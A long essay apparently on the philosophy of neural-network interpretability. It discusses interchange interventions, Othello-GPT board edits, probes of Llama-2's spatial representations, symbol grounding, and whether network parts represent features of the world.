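Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and one of its layers has two neurons. The first neuron holds x + y and the second holds z, but the next layer gives the second neuron a weight of zero and receives z by another route. A probe would read z perfectly from this layer, even though that copy of z has no effect on the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a simple network with this kind of unused information to show that probes can't measure causal roles.

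Ablation would detect the problem. The researcher replaces an activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the network does. Ablating the second neuron would change nothing.

But ablation also has weaknesses. If the neuron is never normally zero, setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike any in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. The network may also have another way to compute the same answer, so removing a part it normally uses may do little harm. Even a clear result gives little evidence of what a neuron represents. Ablating the first neuron would ruin the sums, but so would ablating a neuron that held only x.

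### Swapping one sum for another

Geiger and colleagues use a network that adds three digits to explain a more informative test, the interchange intervention. The researcher starts by writing down an algorithm that the network might be following:

S₁ = x + y

w = z

output = S₁ + w

The next step is to guess where in the network each variable is, say location L₁ for S₁ and L₂ for w. The test then copies part of one run into another:

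1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L₁. If the guess is right, they encode 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite the activations at L₁ with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives when S₁ is 9 and z is 3, which is 12.

An output of 12 fits the guess, but one swap isn't enough. Each number in the second input is 3 higher than its counterpart in the first, so if L₁ held y + z, the result would also be 12 (1 + 11). With (4, 5, 9) as the second input, the algorithm still predicts 12, while a location that held y + z would lead to 15. Geiger and colleagues require a match for every pair of inputs a and a′:

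C(a, with S₁ from a′) = N(a, with L₁ from a′)

Here C is the algorithm and N is the network. With three digits from 0 to 9, there are a thousand inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. If the network passes the test for both S₁ and w, then every intervention on the algorithm has a matching intervention on the network with the same effect. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly gives the effects of changing each variable.

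Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the formal theory, uses this number to measure how close an approximate abstraction is to an exact one.

The method covers all three of Harding's criteria at once. After step 3, L₁ encodes 9 although x + y is 3, and the network's answer is off by exactly the amount this error would produce.

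Researchers have also tried this method on networks whose algorithm nobody knew. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) examines GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It compares five hypotheses about each layer: the numbers are still separate, one of the three pairs has been added (one hypothesis for each pair), or all three numbers have been added. Geiger and colleagues tested two networks that had to say whether one sentence followed from another, where the sentences were full of words like "every", "some" and "no". The network based on a language model called BERT got 88% right and partly matched an algorithm that worked through the sentences phrase by phrase, while the other got 46% right and showed no such structure.

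### Editing the board

Li and colleagues had no recorded activations for the boards they most wanted to test, because some of those boards can't occur in a real game. They edited the activations directly instead. They took a partial game with board B and chose a tile, then changed the activations until the non-linear probe reported a board B′ that differed from B only at that tile. Each small step followed the rule

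x′ = x − α ∂ℓ(p(x), B′)/∂x

where x is the list of activations, p the probe, ℓ the gap between the probe's report and B′, and α the size of the step. When they changed a single layer, the next layer partly restored the original disc, so they repeated the edit at every later layer.

If the network uses the board to choose moves, its predictions should now be legal on B′, even where they are illegal on B. Li and colleagues took the network's N most likely moves, where N is the number of legal moves on B′, and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 test cases, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. For 1,000 boards that legal play could never reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the network can't have memorized which moves follow from an impossible position.

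The edits also produced misrepresentation in Harding's sense. When the activations encoded a black disc on a tile where the moves had left a white one, the network made the mistakes a player would make after misreading that tile.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the finding of a non-linear board representation depended on the labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy reached 99.6% at the best layer, compared with 75% for linear probes that classified discs as black or white, and 61.8% for guessing each tile's most common state at that point in the game. Colour was harder to decode because it depends on both whether the disc belongs to the current player and whose turn it is,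 and a linear probe can't combine those two facts in the right way.

The simpler code also allowed a simpler edit, in which Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into one of the current player's by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc from the board just as well, with an average of 0.02 errors. They had to edit several layers to get these results, and suggested that this might be because later layers compensate for changes to earlier ones, as other researchers had observed in language models. Such compensation would also make an ablation look harmless even if the network normally used what was removed.

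They warned about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. In their example, a neuron in a network that computes gravitational force holds the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a non-linear representation of distance, and another could call it a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity Newton's law uses. Neither could tell from the activations which description is better.

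Nanda and colleagues also found that the board doesn't account for everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game onwards, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, which shouldn't happen if the network always worked out the board first. Late in the game, few tiles are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the full board. Edits still worked at this stage, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably has more than one way to make its predictions and uses the board in at least one of them.

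In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the basic study with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They reported recovering the board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar board features. The original result is therefore not limited to one small network, although some other networks predict well without a coherent model of what they are predicting.

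### Directions that work for the wrong reason

Trained networks seldom keep a variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that takes a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and computes whether the pairs either both match or both differ. Researchers suspected that it first compared the shapes, then compared the faces, and finally compared the two results. They found no set of neurons that behaved like the variable "the faces match", but they did find coordinates that behaved this way after rotating one layer's activation space so that each new coordinate mixed many neurons. They could then swap values in the rotated space, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.

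Searching for the best direction creates a new risk, which Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described in 2023. A swap along a direction can change the output by activating a part of the network that is normally inactive. For example, suppose neuron u is 1 when a property is present and 0 when it is absent, but has no effect on later layers. Neuron d is always 0, but would affect later layers if it changed. A researcher takes the value along the diagonal between u and d from an input with the property and swaps it into an input without the property. The second input's activations (u, d) go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because d has changed, so the network appears to use the diagonal to carry the property, even though neither neuron normally carries it to the output.

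In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that even sensible explanations would count as illusions under the definition that Makelov and his co-authors used, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated their interventions. This is a fair defence of the method in general, since a network that spreads a variable over many neurons will often include some that matter less. But researchers still need to check whether the chosen direction varies when the network runs normally and whether each part of it contributes.

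### Swaps inside a large language model

Othello-GPT is tiny, and its designers knew exactly what to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues make a functional claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other commercial models from Anthropic. They claim that a small part of each model's activations holds concepts that the model can report, keep in mind when told to, and reason with, while most of its processing does not use these concepts. They compare this part to the "global workspace" in a neuroscientific theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when it is available to many brain processes. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

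They find these concepts with a method they call the Jacobian lens. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a score to every possible next token. If someone nudges the activations in a middle layer, the final layer changes too, and a table called a Jacobian matrix gives the rate at which each number there changes. The researchers average these matrices over a thousand prompts:

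J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Here h is the list of activations in the middle layer, and h_final is the list in the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. Combining J with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving h along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word "spider" now or later.

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens gives it a high score in the middle layers. The researchers measured how far the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The model's top answer changed to 6.

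Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, a swap of this kind produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" direction might already contain a bit of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. But Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer itself, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model works out "spider" first and uses it to get the number.

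They also tested whether different computations use the same direction. They swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match China. Across sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked well for countries and badly for number words. A failed swap could mean either that the model doesn't use the concept or that the lens found the wrong direction for it.

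Another experiment found that a model used a readable representation for some tasks but not for others. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates whatever the task. When the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language of the passage, and gave Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It must have had some information about the language to do this, but that information didn't come from the direction the lens could read. A probe alone would not have revealed this difference, because its result would have been the same on every task.

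Ablation separated tasks in a similar way. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those that matched words the model was about to output. When they used the widest range, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification barely changed. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because the written steps contained information that the activations would otherwise have had to carry.

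Together, the swaps and ablations are good evidence that these directions have particular functions. The argument that they form a single workspace is weaker because it also depends on an analogy with the brain that the researchers call partial.

### When the mapping does the work

The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require the recoding of a layer to be as simple as a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible recoding, however complicated, and proved that under fairly weak assumptions, any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard summarize the assumptions as requiring that the network give the right outputs, be large enough to fit the algorithm, and lose almost no information in its layers.

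For example, suppose one layer of the adding network merely copies x, y and z into three neurons. A researcher recodes these as x + y, x − y and z, so the input (1, 2, 3) gives 3, −1 and 3. The researcher replaces the first value with its counterpart from (4, 5, 6), which is 9, and converts back. The neurons now hold 4, 5 and 3, and the network outputs 12. The layer has passed the test for x + y although it hasn't added anything, because the recoding did the addition. A linear recoding was enough because addition is linear. A non-linear recoding can make a layer pass the test for far more complicated steps, as long as the layer still distinguishes different inputs.

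Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". With a powerful enough recoding, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%. They also got the algorithm to match very small trained models that can't do the task. A high score with an unrestricted recoding is therefore no evidence that a network uses the algorithm's variables.

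Restricting researchers to linear recodings avoids the general result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Some small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols don't. They store each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, and no linear recoding can separate the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that nobody had yet found a variable with a non-linear code playing a causal role in a pretrained large language model. This gives the assumption some support, though most researchers have only looked for linear codes.

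Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to trade accuracy against the complexity of the recoding. But they also found that, as training went on, the language models needed less complex recodings to reach perfect accuracy. Considering a score together with the simplest recoding that achieves it could therefore distinguish trained from untrained networks, even where the score alone can't.

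Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that the theorem gives a method for controlling a network in terms that people understand, so anyone who thinks causal explanation requires control has little reason to object. They are inclined to accept that a network implements any algorithm it matches in this way, at least if the aim is to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs.

They also present a circuit that is a difficult case for this view. It does the task with the shapes and faces, but one unit computes the final answer directly from all four items, and the output copies it. A second unit checks whether the shapes match, but no other unit uses its result. A researcher can calculate whether the faces match by combining the values of the two units, so the circuit implements the step-by-step algorithm under a suitable recoding. But no unit compares the faces, and the researcher has to rewrite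 the first unit's rule to change the supposed variable.

For cases like this, they add a requirement about new inputs. If a network really compares the faces and then uses the result, it should still work when arrows replace the faces, provided it can tell up from down. A recoding fitted to one set of inputs gives no reason to expect this. They cite work in which variables found with linear recodings helped predict how a model would perform on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed. This practical benefit is the best available reason to prefer simple recodings. They acknowledge that different kinds of system may need different restrictions.

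### The claim that a passed test supports

Researchers who report a passed test have to state which inputs they used, which activations they changed, what recoding they allowed, what algorithm they compared the network with, and how often the two agreed. For Othello-GPT, the claim would be that in 1,000 test positions, adding a fixed vector for one tile at each layer changed the predicted moves to those that are legal on the edited board, with an average of 0.10 errors. Since this edit was a simple addition, and the more elaborate edits by Li and colleagues had worked even for boards that legal play could never reach, it is reasonable to say more simply that the network uses a representation of the board to predict moves.

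The claim covers only inputs like those in the test. Other algorithms may also fit, and Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that several can match the same network. The network may reach the same output by other routes too, such as the shortcut that Othello-GPT may use late in the game.

The claim is also about Othello-GPT, not the game of Othello. To train their probes and score their edits, Li and colleagues needed the true board and legal moves for every position, which they got from a program that applied the rules of the game.

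## Does a network trained to predict represent the world, or only its data?

The place cell N varies with the rat's position only because position changes what the rat senses, so N also varies with the light reaching the rat's eyes. The distality problem is to explain why N should represent the distant cause, position, rather than the nearer signal, light. The disjunction problem was about alternative causes, such as a horse and a cow at night, whereas the distality problem is about successive links in a single causal chain. Baker and colleagues mention neurons in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. The firing of these neurons correlates with both edges in the image and boundaries between objects in the world, so they could represent either.

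Measuring information doesn't help, because the nearer signal always does at least as well. If a condition X in the world affects an internal state R only through a signal D, then

I(X; R) ≤ I(D; R)

An account based on function does better. The north arm of the maze looks different in lamplight and in daylight, but turning right leads the rat to food in both. The successful turns all happen at the same place in the maze, though under different patterns of light.

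Low loss on recorded answers plays the role in a network's training that food plays for a frog. Cojocariu (2026) points out in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that a frog that strikes at pellets goes hungry, but ElemNet's training had no such penalty. If density functional theory gives the wrong energy for some family of compounds, ElemNet lowers its loss by reproducing the wrong value. Its designers wanted to find real materials, which also counts towards its task function, but where the calculated and actual energies differ, training alone favoured states that track the calculation.

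Richer data wouldn't remove the problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime. A network that learned to predict the next few seconds in millions of these recordings would connect words with sights, sounds and movements, but it would still have access only to recordings.

For a language model, the causal chain is longer. Paris affects the people who live in or visit it, they write sentences, and those sentences shape the model. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask whether such models represent real-world entities or only "syntactic and distributional properties of words", meaning grammar and which words tend to appear together.

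### Looking for a map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models trained on text. They collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 places around the world, made similar lists for the United States and New York City, and added three lists of dated items. They ran each name through the model and recorded the activations at its last token. A linear probe then learned to convert activations into coordinates or dates. With A for the table of activations, Y for the true values and W for the probe's weights, its training minimized

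‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the second term discourages large weights. The table gives R² for names that the probe had not seen, with activations from 60% of the way through the model. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores about 0.

| Dataset | Linear probe, 7 billion parameters | Linear probe, 70 billion | Non-linear probe, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
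| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Non-linear probes did hardly better, so the information is available in a linear format.

A probe could score well even if the model had no map. If the model has a separate direction for each country, for example, the probe can learn from its labels where France is and place every French town in the middle of France. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on data that left out one country, then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance is 0.5. For the largest model, the average error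 rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when they held a country out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial layout and that the probe memorizes how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that a hierarchy of regions, none of them matching a country, could produce the same result.

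They also looked for signs that the model uses the information. In the smallest Llama-2 they found single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. Setting one of these to zero most harmed predictions such as "Europe" in a phrase calling Mount Etna one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. Setting another to zero most harmed predictions of climatologists' codes for tropical climates. Fixing a "time neuron" at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book was written.

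Gurnee and Tegmark argued that language models learn coherent representations that reflect the real world, rather than a huge collection of superficial statistics.

### Deriving the geometry from word counts

These two options may not exclude each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived map-like geometry from one of the simplest statistics there is, the frequency with which two words occur near each other. They began with word embedding models, which learn from this statistic alone and give each word a fixed list of numbers. For words i and j, the quantity that matters is approximately

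log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

which is positive when the words occur together more often than chance. Karkada and colleagues assumed that for some families of words it depends only on distance. January and March, for example, would go together as strongly as June and August. They found that this describes real text well.

Each row of the table for the twelve months is then the same list of numbers, shifted by one place. Tables of this kind always break down into sine and cosine waves, and the model stores the strongest waves first. The first pair gives month n the coordinates

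(a cos(2πn/12), a sin(2πn/12))

so the months lie on a circle in the right order. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. For the contiguous US states, the researchers built a table in which co-occurrence depended only on the distance between states. Its strongest patterns were broad waves across the map, and similar waves appeared in word embeddings and in a large language model.

This also explains why linear probes do so well. A weighted sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can read off latitude even if the model has no direction that stands for latitude.

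The geometry doesn't depend on a few telling sentences either. Karkada and colleagues took word statistics from Wikipedia, deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, and still recovered the circle (leaving out May, which is also a verb). Other words had filled the gap. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and many other words are seasonal too. They modelled this with a hidden variable t, the time of year:

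P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

Here tᵢ is the season in which word i is most common, and g is largest when t is close to tᵢ. Averaging over the year gives the dependence on distance assumed earlier. Since thousands of words share the variable, removing the entries for twelve of them has little effect.

The theory covers word embeddings and doesn't yet fully explain the observed match with large language models. Language models also adjust a word's representation to its context, which word embeddings can't do. Still, the result means that a high R² for latitude in the Llama-2 probes can't show that the model has gone beyond the statistics of text, because those statistics already contain a rough map.

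### Do the cities explain the success?

On Shea's theory, content comes from the relation that most directly explains a system's success. For Llama-2, the question is whether we can explain its success without mentioning where cities are.

The argument that a model represents only text starts from what training rewarded. If Lyon and Marseille had swapped places but everyone had still written the same sentences, training would have produced the same model, and it would have predicted those sentences equally well. If the cities had stayed where they were but people had written different sentences about them, the model would have been different. The positions of cities therefore affect the model's success only by affecting text. Karkada and colleagues strengthen this argument by deriving the geometry from word counts, without using the cities' locations.

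The case that a network represents the world is strongest when the network predicts sentences written after its training ended. Regularities in the training text explain why the network fits that text, but not why the same regularities appear in new text. People who never read the training data still mention Marseille together with Toulon because the two cities are near each other. The hidden variable in the derivation for months, the time of year, similarly explains why so many unrelated words have matching statistics.

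Fiction weakens this argument. In 2012 Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. New stories by its fans would presumably keep Mordor next to Gondor, so the common cause of old and new text can be a story that writers share. For text about Marseille, the common cause is a real coast, but we know that from maps and travel.

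For a model trained only to predict text, Shea's wording better fits the view that the model represents its data, because the positions of cities explain its success indirectly, through their effect on the text. The view that it represents the world becomes more plausible if its task is to cope with whatever people go on to write. The experiments on Llama-2 are compatible with both descriptions of the task.

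### The argument over grounding

In philosophy, this dispute goes back to the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. A person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can keep looking up symbols without learning what any of them refers to. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the idea in 2020 by imagining an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers. It learns the statistics of their messages well enough to impersonate each of them, although it has never come across a coconut or a tree. Many people feel that its messages mean something only to the humans who read them.

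Coelho Mollo and Millière think this intuition is misleading. They separate referential grounding, which connects a representation to a thing in the world, from other senses of "grounding", such as links between words and sensory images. They hold that referential grounding requires a causal-informational relation to the thing and a suitable history of learning or selection, so a matching structure alone isn't enough.

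Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet the first requirement through testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts about it are about uranium, because what they have heard and read leads back to people who handled it. The text a language model is trained on leads back to those people too. The second requirement is harder to meet, because success at predicting the next token is measured against text. In a 2026 blog post about the final version of their paper, they tentatively suggested that prediction alone may be enough in formally constrained domains such as board games. Othello-GPT is a favourable case because the moves and the rules together determine the board, so a list of legal moves can't misdescribe the position the way a guidebook can misdescribe a city.

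In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend externalism about AI systems, the view that their content depends on facts outside them. Their main example is SmartCredit, a fictional network that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank then refuses her a mortgage. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness, which she can't learn from a list of the network's weights. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that causal history makes SmartCredit's outputs about risk. They adapt Saul Kripke's account of names, on which "Aristotle" refers to a particular man because a chain of uses leads back to him, even if a speaker's beliefs about him are false. They also think existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings, and philosophers need to make them more abstract before applying them to AI.

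SmartCredit also has a distality problem. It was trained to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases, whether or not the borrowers later repaid. A low score from SmartCredit could therefore mean "poor credit risk" or "an assessor would have scored this person low". An externalist can answer that the assessors' scores were already about credit risk and that SmartCredit inherited this content through training, as a speaker who learns a name from others inherits its reference.

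Cojocariu rejects content that arrives in this way because he thinks grounding begins with an organism's own encounters. A child who learns the word "cat" has usually met cats already and attaches the word to that experience. He argues that language models start with words and never encounter the things those words describe, so their link to the world is "inherited ancestry" from the people who wrote and rated the text. He concludes that no language-based test can distinguish grounding from a very good command of language.

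The uranium example is a problem for this view because people also depend on others' contact with the world for most of what they can talk about. Cojocariu could reply that people connect such words to others they learned through experience, which a text-trained model cannot do. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that depending completely on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case. The disagreement is over whether this indirect contact is enough for a model to represent the world, and probing Llama-2 cannot settle it.

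### Feedback from people

Coelho Mollo and Millière's most direct argument is that reinforcement learning from human feedback gives a language model a new function, to produce true statements, and that whether the model succeeds depends on how the world is. This training comes after the model has learned to predict text. People rank several answers to the same prompt by standards such as truthfulness, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

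Training with a reward model probably changes the task function, since the model is no longer rewarded simply for continuing text as people would. But the reward model predicts what raters prefer, so if raters believe a popular error, training rewards the model for repeating it. The function could then be to say what is true or to say what raters believe is true. This is the distality problem again, with raters in place of text. Where raters check facts carefully, the function is more plausibly to say what is true, because the facts then help to explain the rankings.

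The argument also has to apply to particular states. Gurnee and Tegmark used the base versions of Llama-2, which had not had this kind of fine-tuning, so the argument gives no reason to think that the states they probed represent the world. Even in a fine-tuned model, a state might survive from earlier training without having helped to earn any reward. Researchers would have to show that fine-tuning kept or strengthened the state because it carried information that made answers true.

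Robots are a clearer case. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models that learn from images, language and records of movement together, in which some internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that have the right result. If a gripper closes beside a cup, it has failed to pick up the cup regardless of what anyone thinks or writes about it.

### Worldly content can be false

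Suppose Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that some states in a language model are about cities. Those states could still be wrong about the cities, because, as the two note, a state can have such content whether or not it is accurate. Prey animals, for example, often represent a predator that isn't there, because a false alarm does them less harm than missing a real predator.

Training could also lead a model to track features of the world that match no human concept, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their 2026 post. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly expect that Llama-2 encodes location using a mesh of reference points at several scales, so even a state that is about a place may not represent its latitude.

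Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles, although many people assume the opposite because most of Nevada lies east of California. If this assumption shaped what people wrote, a model trained on their text might place Reno to the east. The model's internal state would be false if it represents Reno's position, but it may be accurate if it represents how people write. The model's activations and loss are the same either way. A researcher with an atlas would notice the mistake, but someone learning geography from the model would have no reason to suspect it.

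## Why does usefulness for prediction not show that a network's parts correspond to parts of the world?

To catch a model's mistake about Reno, a researcher has to know which property to compare the activations with. Duede raises a more basic problem, which is that someone who picks out a part of a network because it helps with prediction may have no reason to think it stands for any feature of the world, accurately or not.

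### Duede's argument

His contrast case is ordinary least squares regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. A regression for house prices might be

price = b₀ + b₁ × area + b₂ × age

The weight b₁ is the predicted difference in price between two houses of the same age when one is one square metre larger. Every part of the formula has a meaning in terms of houses, so the model is a fine-grained representation. A network for the same task has the same inputs and output, with thousands of other numbers in between.

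In outline, the 2023 text argues as follows:

1. A network's inputs and outputs denote features of its target.
2. The layered composition of the network gives no reason to think that its hidden parts do so too.
3. Nor does the fact that the network distributes information over many units.
4. So the network is at most a highly idealized model of its target.

The first premise is easy to accept. ElemNet's sodium input denotes the share of sodium in a compound because the network's builders chose that meaning. Nobody chose a meaning for the hidden-layer activations, so any meaning they have must come from somewhere else.

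Composition might seem to supply it. If pixels are about a scene, then edges computed from pixels should be about the scene as well, and so should the object parts computed from edges. A tiny network shows why this doesn't follow. It takes the length l and width w of a rectangle and outputs the perimeter, 2l + 2w. In one version, the two hidden neurons hold l and w, and the last layer doubles both and adds them. In another version, the hidden neurons hold

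a = 3l + w

b = l − w

and the last layer computes a − b, which is also 2l + 2w. The two versions agree on every rectangle, and their inputs and outputs have the same meanings. But nobody describes rectangles by three times the length plus the width.

The quantity 3l + w is a property of a rectangle, but by this standard every activation in every network denotes a property of the input, namely whatever combination of inputs produces it. A scientist can learn something from an activation only if she can identify the property without running the network.

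Knowing that a network's code is distributed across many neurons isn't enough to work out what it means either. A layer with 500 neurons allows an unlimited number of patterns, so even if some patterns have meanings that no single neuron has, we would still need to know which ones to interpret. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* summarizes the doubts by noting that neurons often respond to odd mixtures of features and that some weights may mean nothing.

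The 2023 abstract concludes that networks are "best understood as highly idealized models". A frictionless plane is also an idealized model, and physicists learn a lot from it. Sullivan also treats networks in science as highly idealized toy models in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, and thinks they can still bring epistemic success.

In the abstract of the 2025 revision, Duede drops "idealized" and instead doubts that networks in general encode "locally semantically decomposable" representations. What they can represent is "largely global" and does not divide into stable local parts.

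This is a better statement of the thesis because idealization and decomposability are separate. The textbook formula for a pendulum's period, T = 2π√(L/g), is idealized, since it ignores air resistance and holds only for small swings, but each of its parts still has a meaning. L is the pendulum's length and g is the strength of gravity. A network could be the opposite, predicting very accurately though no part of it means anything by itself. The revised claim is also open to evidence, because we may lack a good reason to believe something now and find one later.

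### Directions instead of neurons

Research on language models has since supplied some reasons. Suppose a layer has two activations but three properties to keep track of, and the properties seldom occur together. The network can give each property its own direction, 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). The next layer reads off a property by using the numbers in that property's direction as weights. This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, and a rectified linear unit sets the negative values to zero. Each direction has a clear meaning, even though the first activation looks meaningless because it changes with all three properties. The readings are less accurate when B and C occur together, because the activations add up to (−1, 0) and B and C each read as 0.5 instead of 1.

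Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and they use sparse autoencoders to search for the directions. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they strengthened this direction, the model mentioned the bridge in answers about other things.

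An essay on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, describes a sense of "distributed" that fits such cases. The code for a green square is spread over two independent features, "green" and "square", and each can combine with other features. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) argues more generally that features map linearly to a network's activations and that sparse coding can recover them. Its argument draws on identifiability theory, which studies when data are enough to determine the hidden variables behind them.

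These results are a good answer to the argument that no part of a network has a meaning because the code is distributed. Othello-GPT is the clearest counterexample, because researchers could edit its representation of the board one tile at a time. But they knew in advance what to look for, and their success gives little reason to expect parts with equally clear meanings in a network that predicts the properties of materials.

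In the 2025 abstract, parts must be stable as well as local, and the evidence for stability is mixed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that when they trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, about 30% of the features recurred. Each run may have found a different sample from a larger set of real features. Or the activations may allow many equally good dictionaries of features, in which case none of them gives the network's own parts.

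Even a direction that keeps turning up can be ambiguous. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes features that researchers can steer along a direction from features that a linear probe can read, and the two directions need not be the same. Suppose a layer stores the amounts p and q of two properties as

h = p(1, 0) + q(1, 1) = (p + q, q)

A probe recovers p by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). To raise p by 1 and leave q unchanged, a researcher has to add (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction would raise p by 2 and lower q by 1. Either direction could reasonably be said to represent p.

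*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the related risk that a network contains several "echo" vectors for one concept, with different effects on the output. Searching for vectors with a clear meaning could also miss information about relations, such as which attribute belongs to which object.

Researchers who want to discover something new face a further difficulty. *From superposition to sparse codes* notes that nobody knows a network's true features, so researchers use interpretability to people as a proxy. The Golden Gate Bridge direction got its name because people already knew about the bridge. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* examines a definition of a feature as a property of the input that any large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. This definition makes sense only if those properties are real to begin with. We can safely assume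 that bridges are real, but a scientist studying a poorly understood material is trying to find out which of its properties are real.

So the later findings answer the distribution premise, and they give good reason to believe in local parts in a few networks, though not in networks generally. They also depend on outside knowledge of what the parts might mean.

### Four claims about the target

A world-directed reading usually makes more than one claim, and the claims need different evidence:

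1. A state of the network denotes a property of the target.
2. The property is real, and not a by-product of how people collected or processed the data.
3. Relations between states match relations between properties in the target.
4. Those relations are causal, so that changing one property would change another.

The first claim can be true without the third. The number on a footballer's shirt denotes a player, but we can't infer anything about the players who wear 10 and 7 from the fact that 10 is greater than 7. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, suggests that some representations in language models are "purely nominal" in this way, with no meaningful structural relationship between the vehicles and what they represent.

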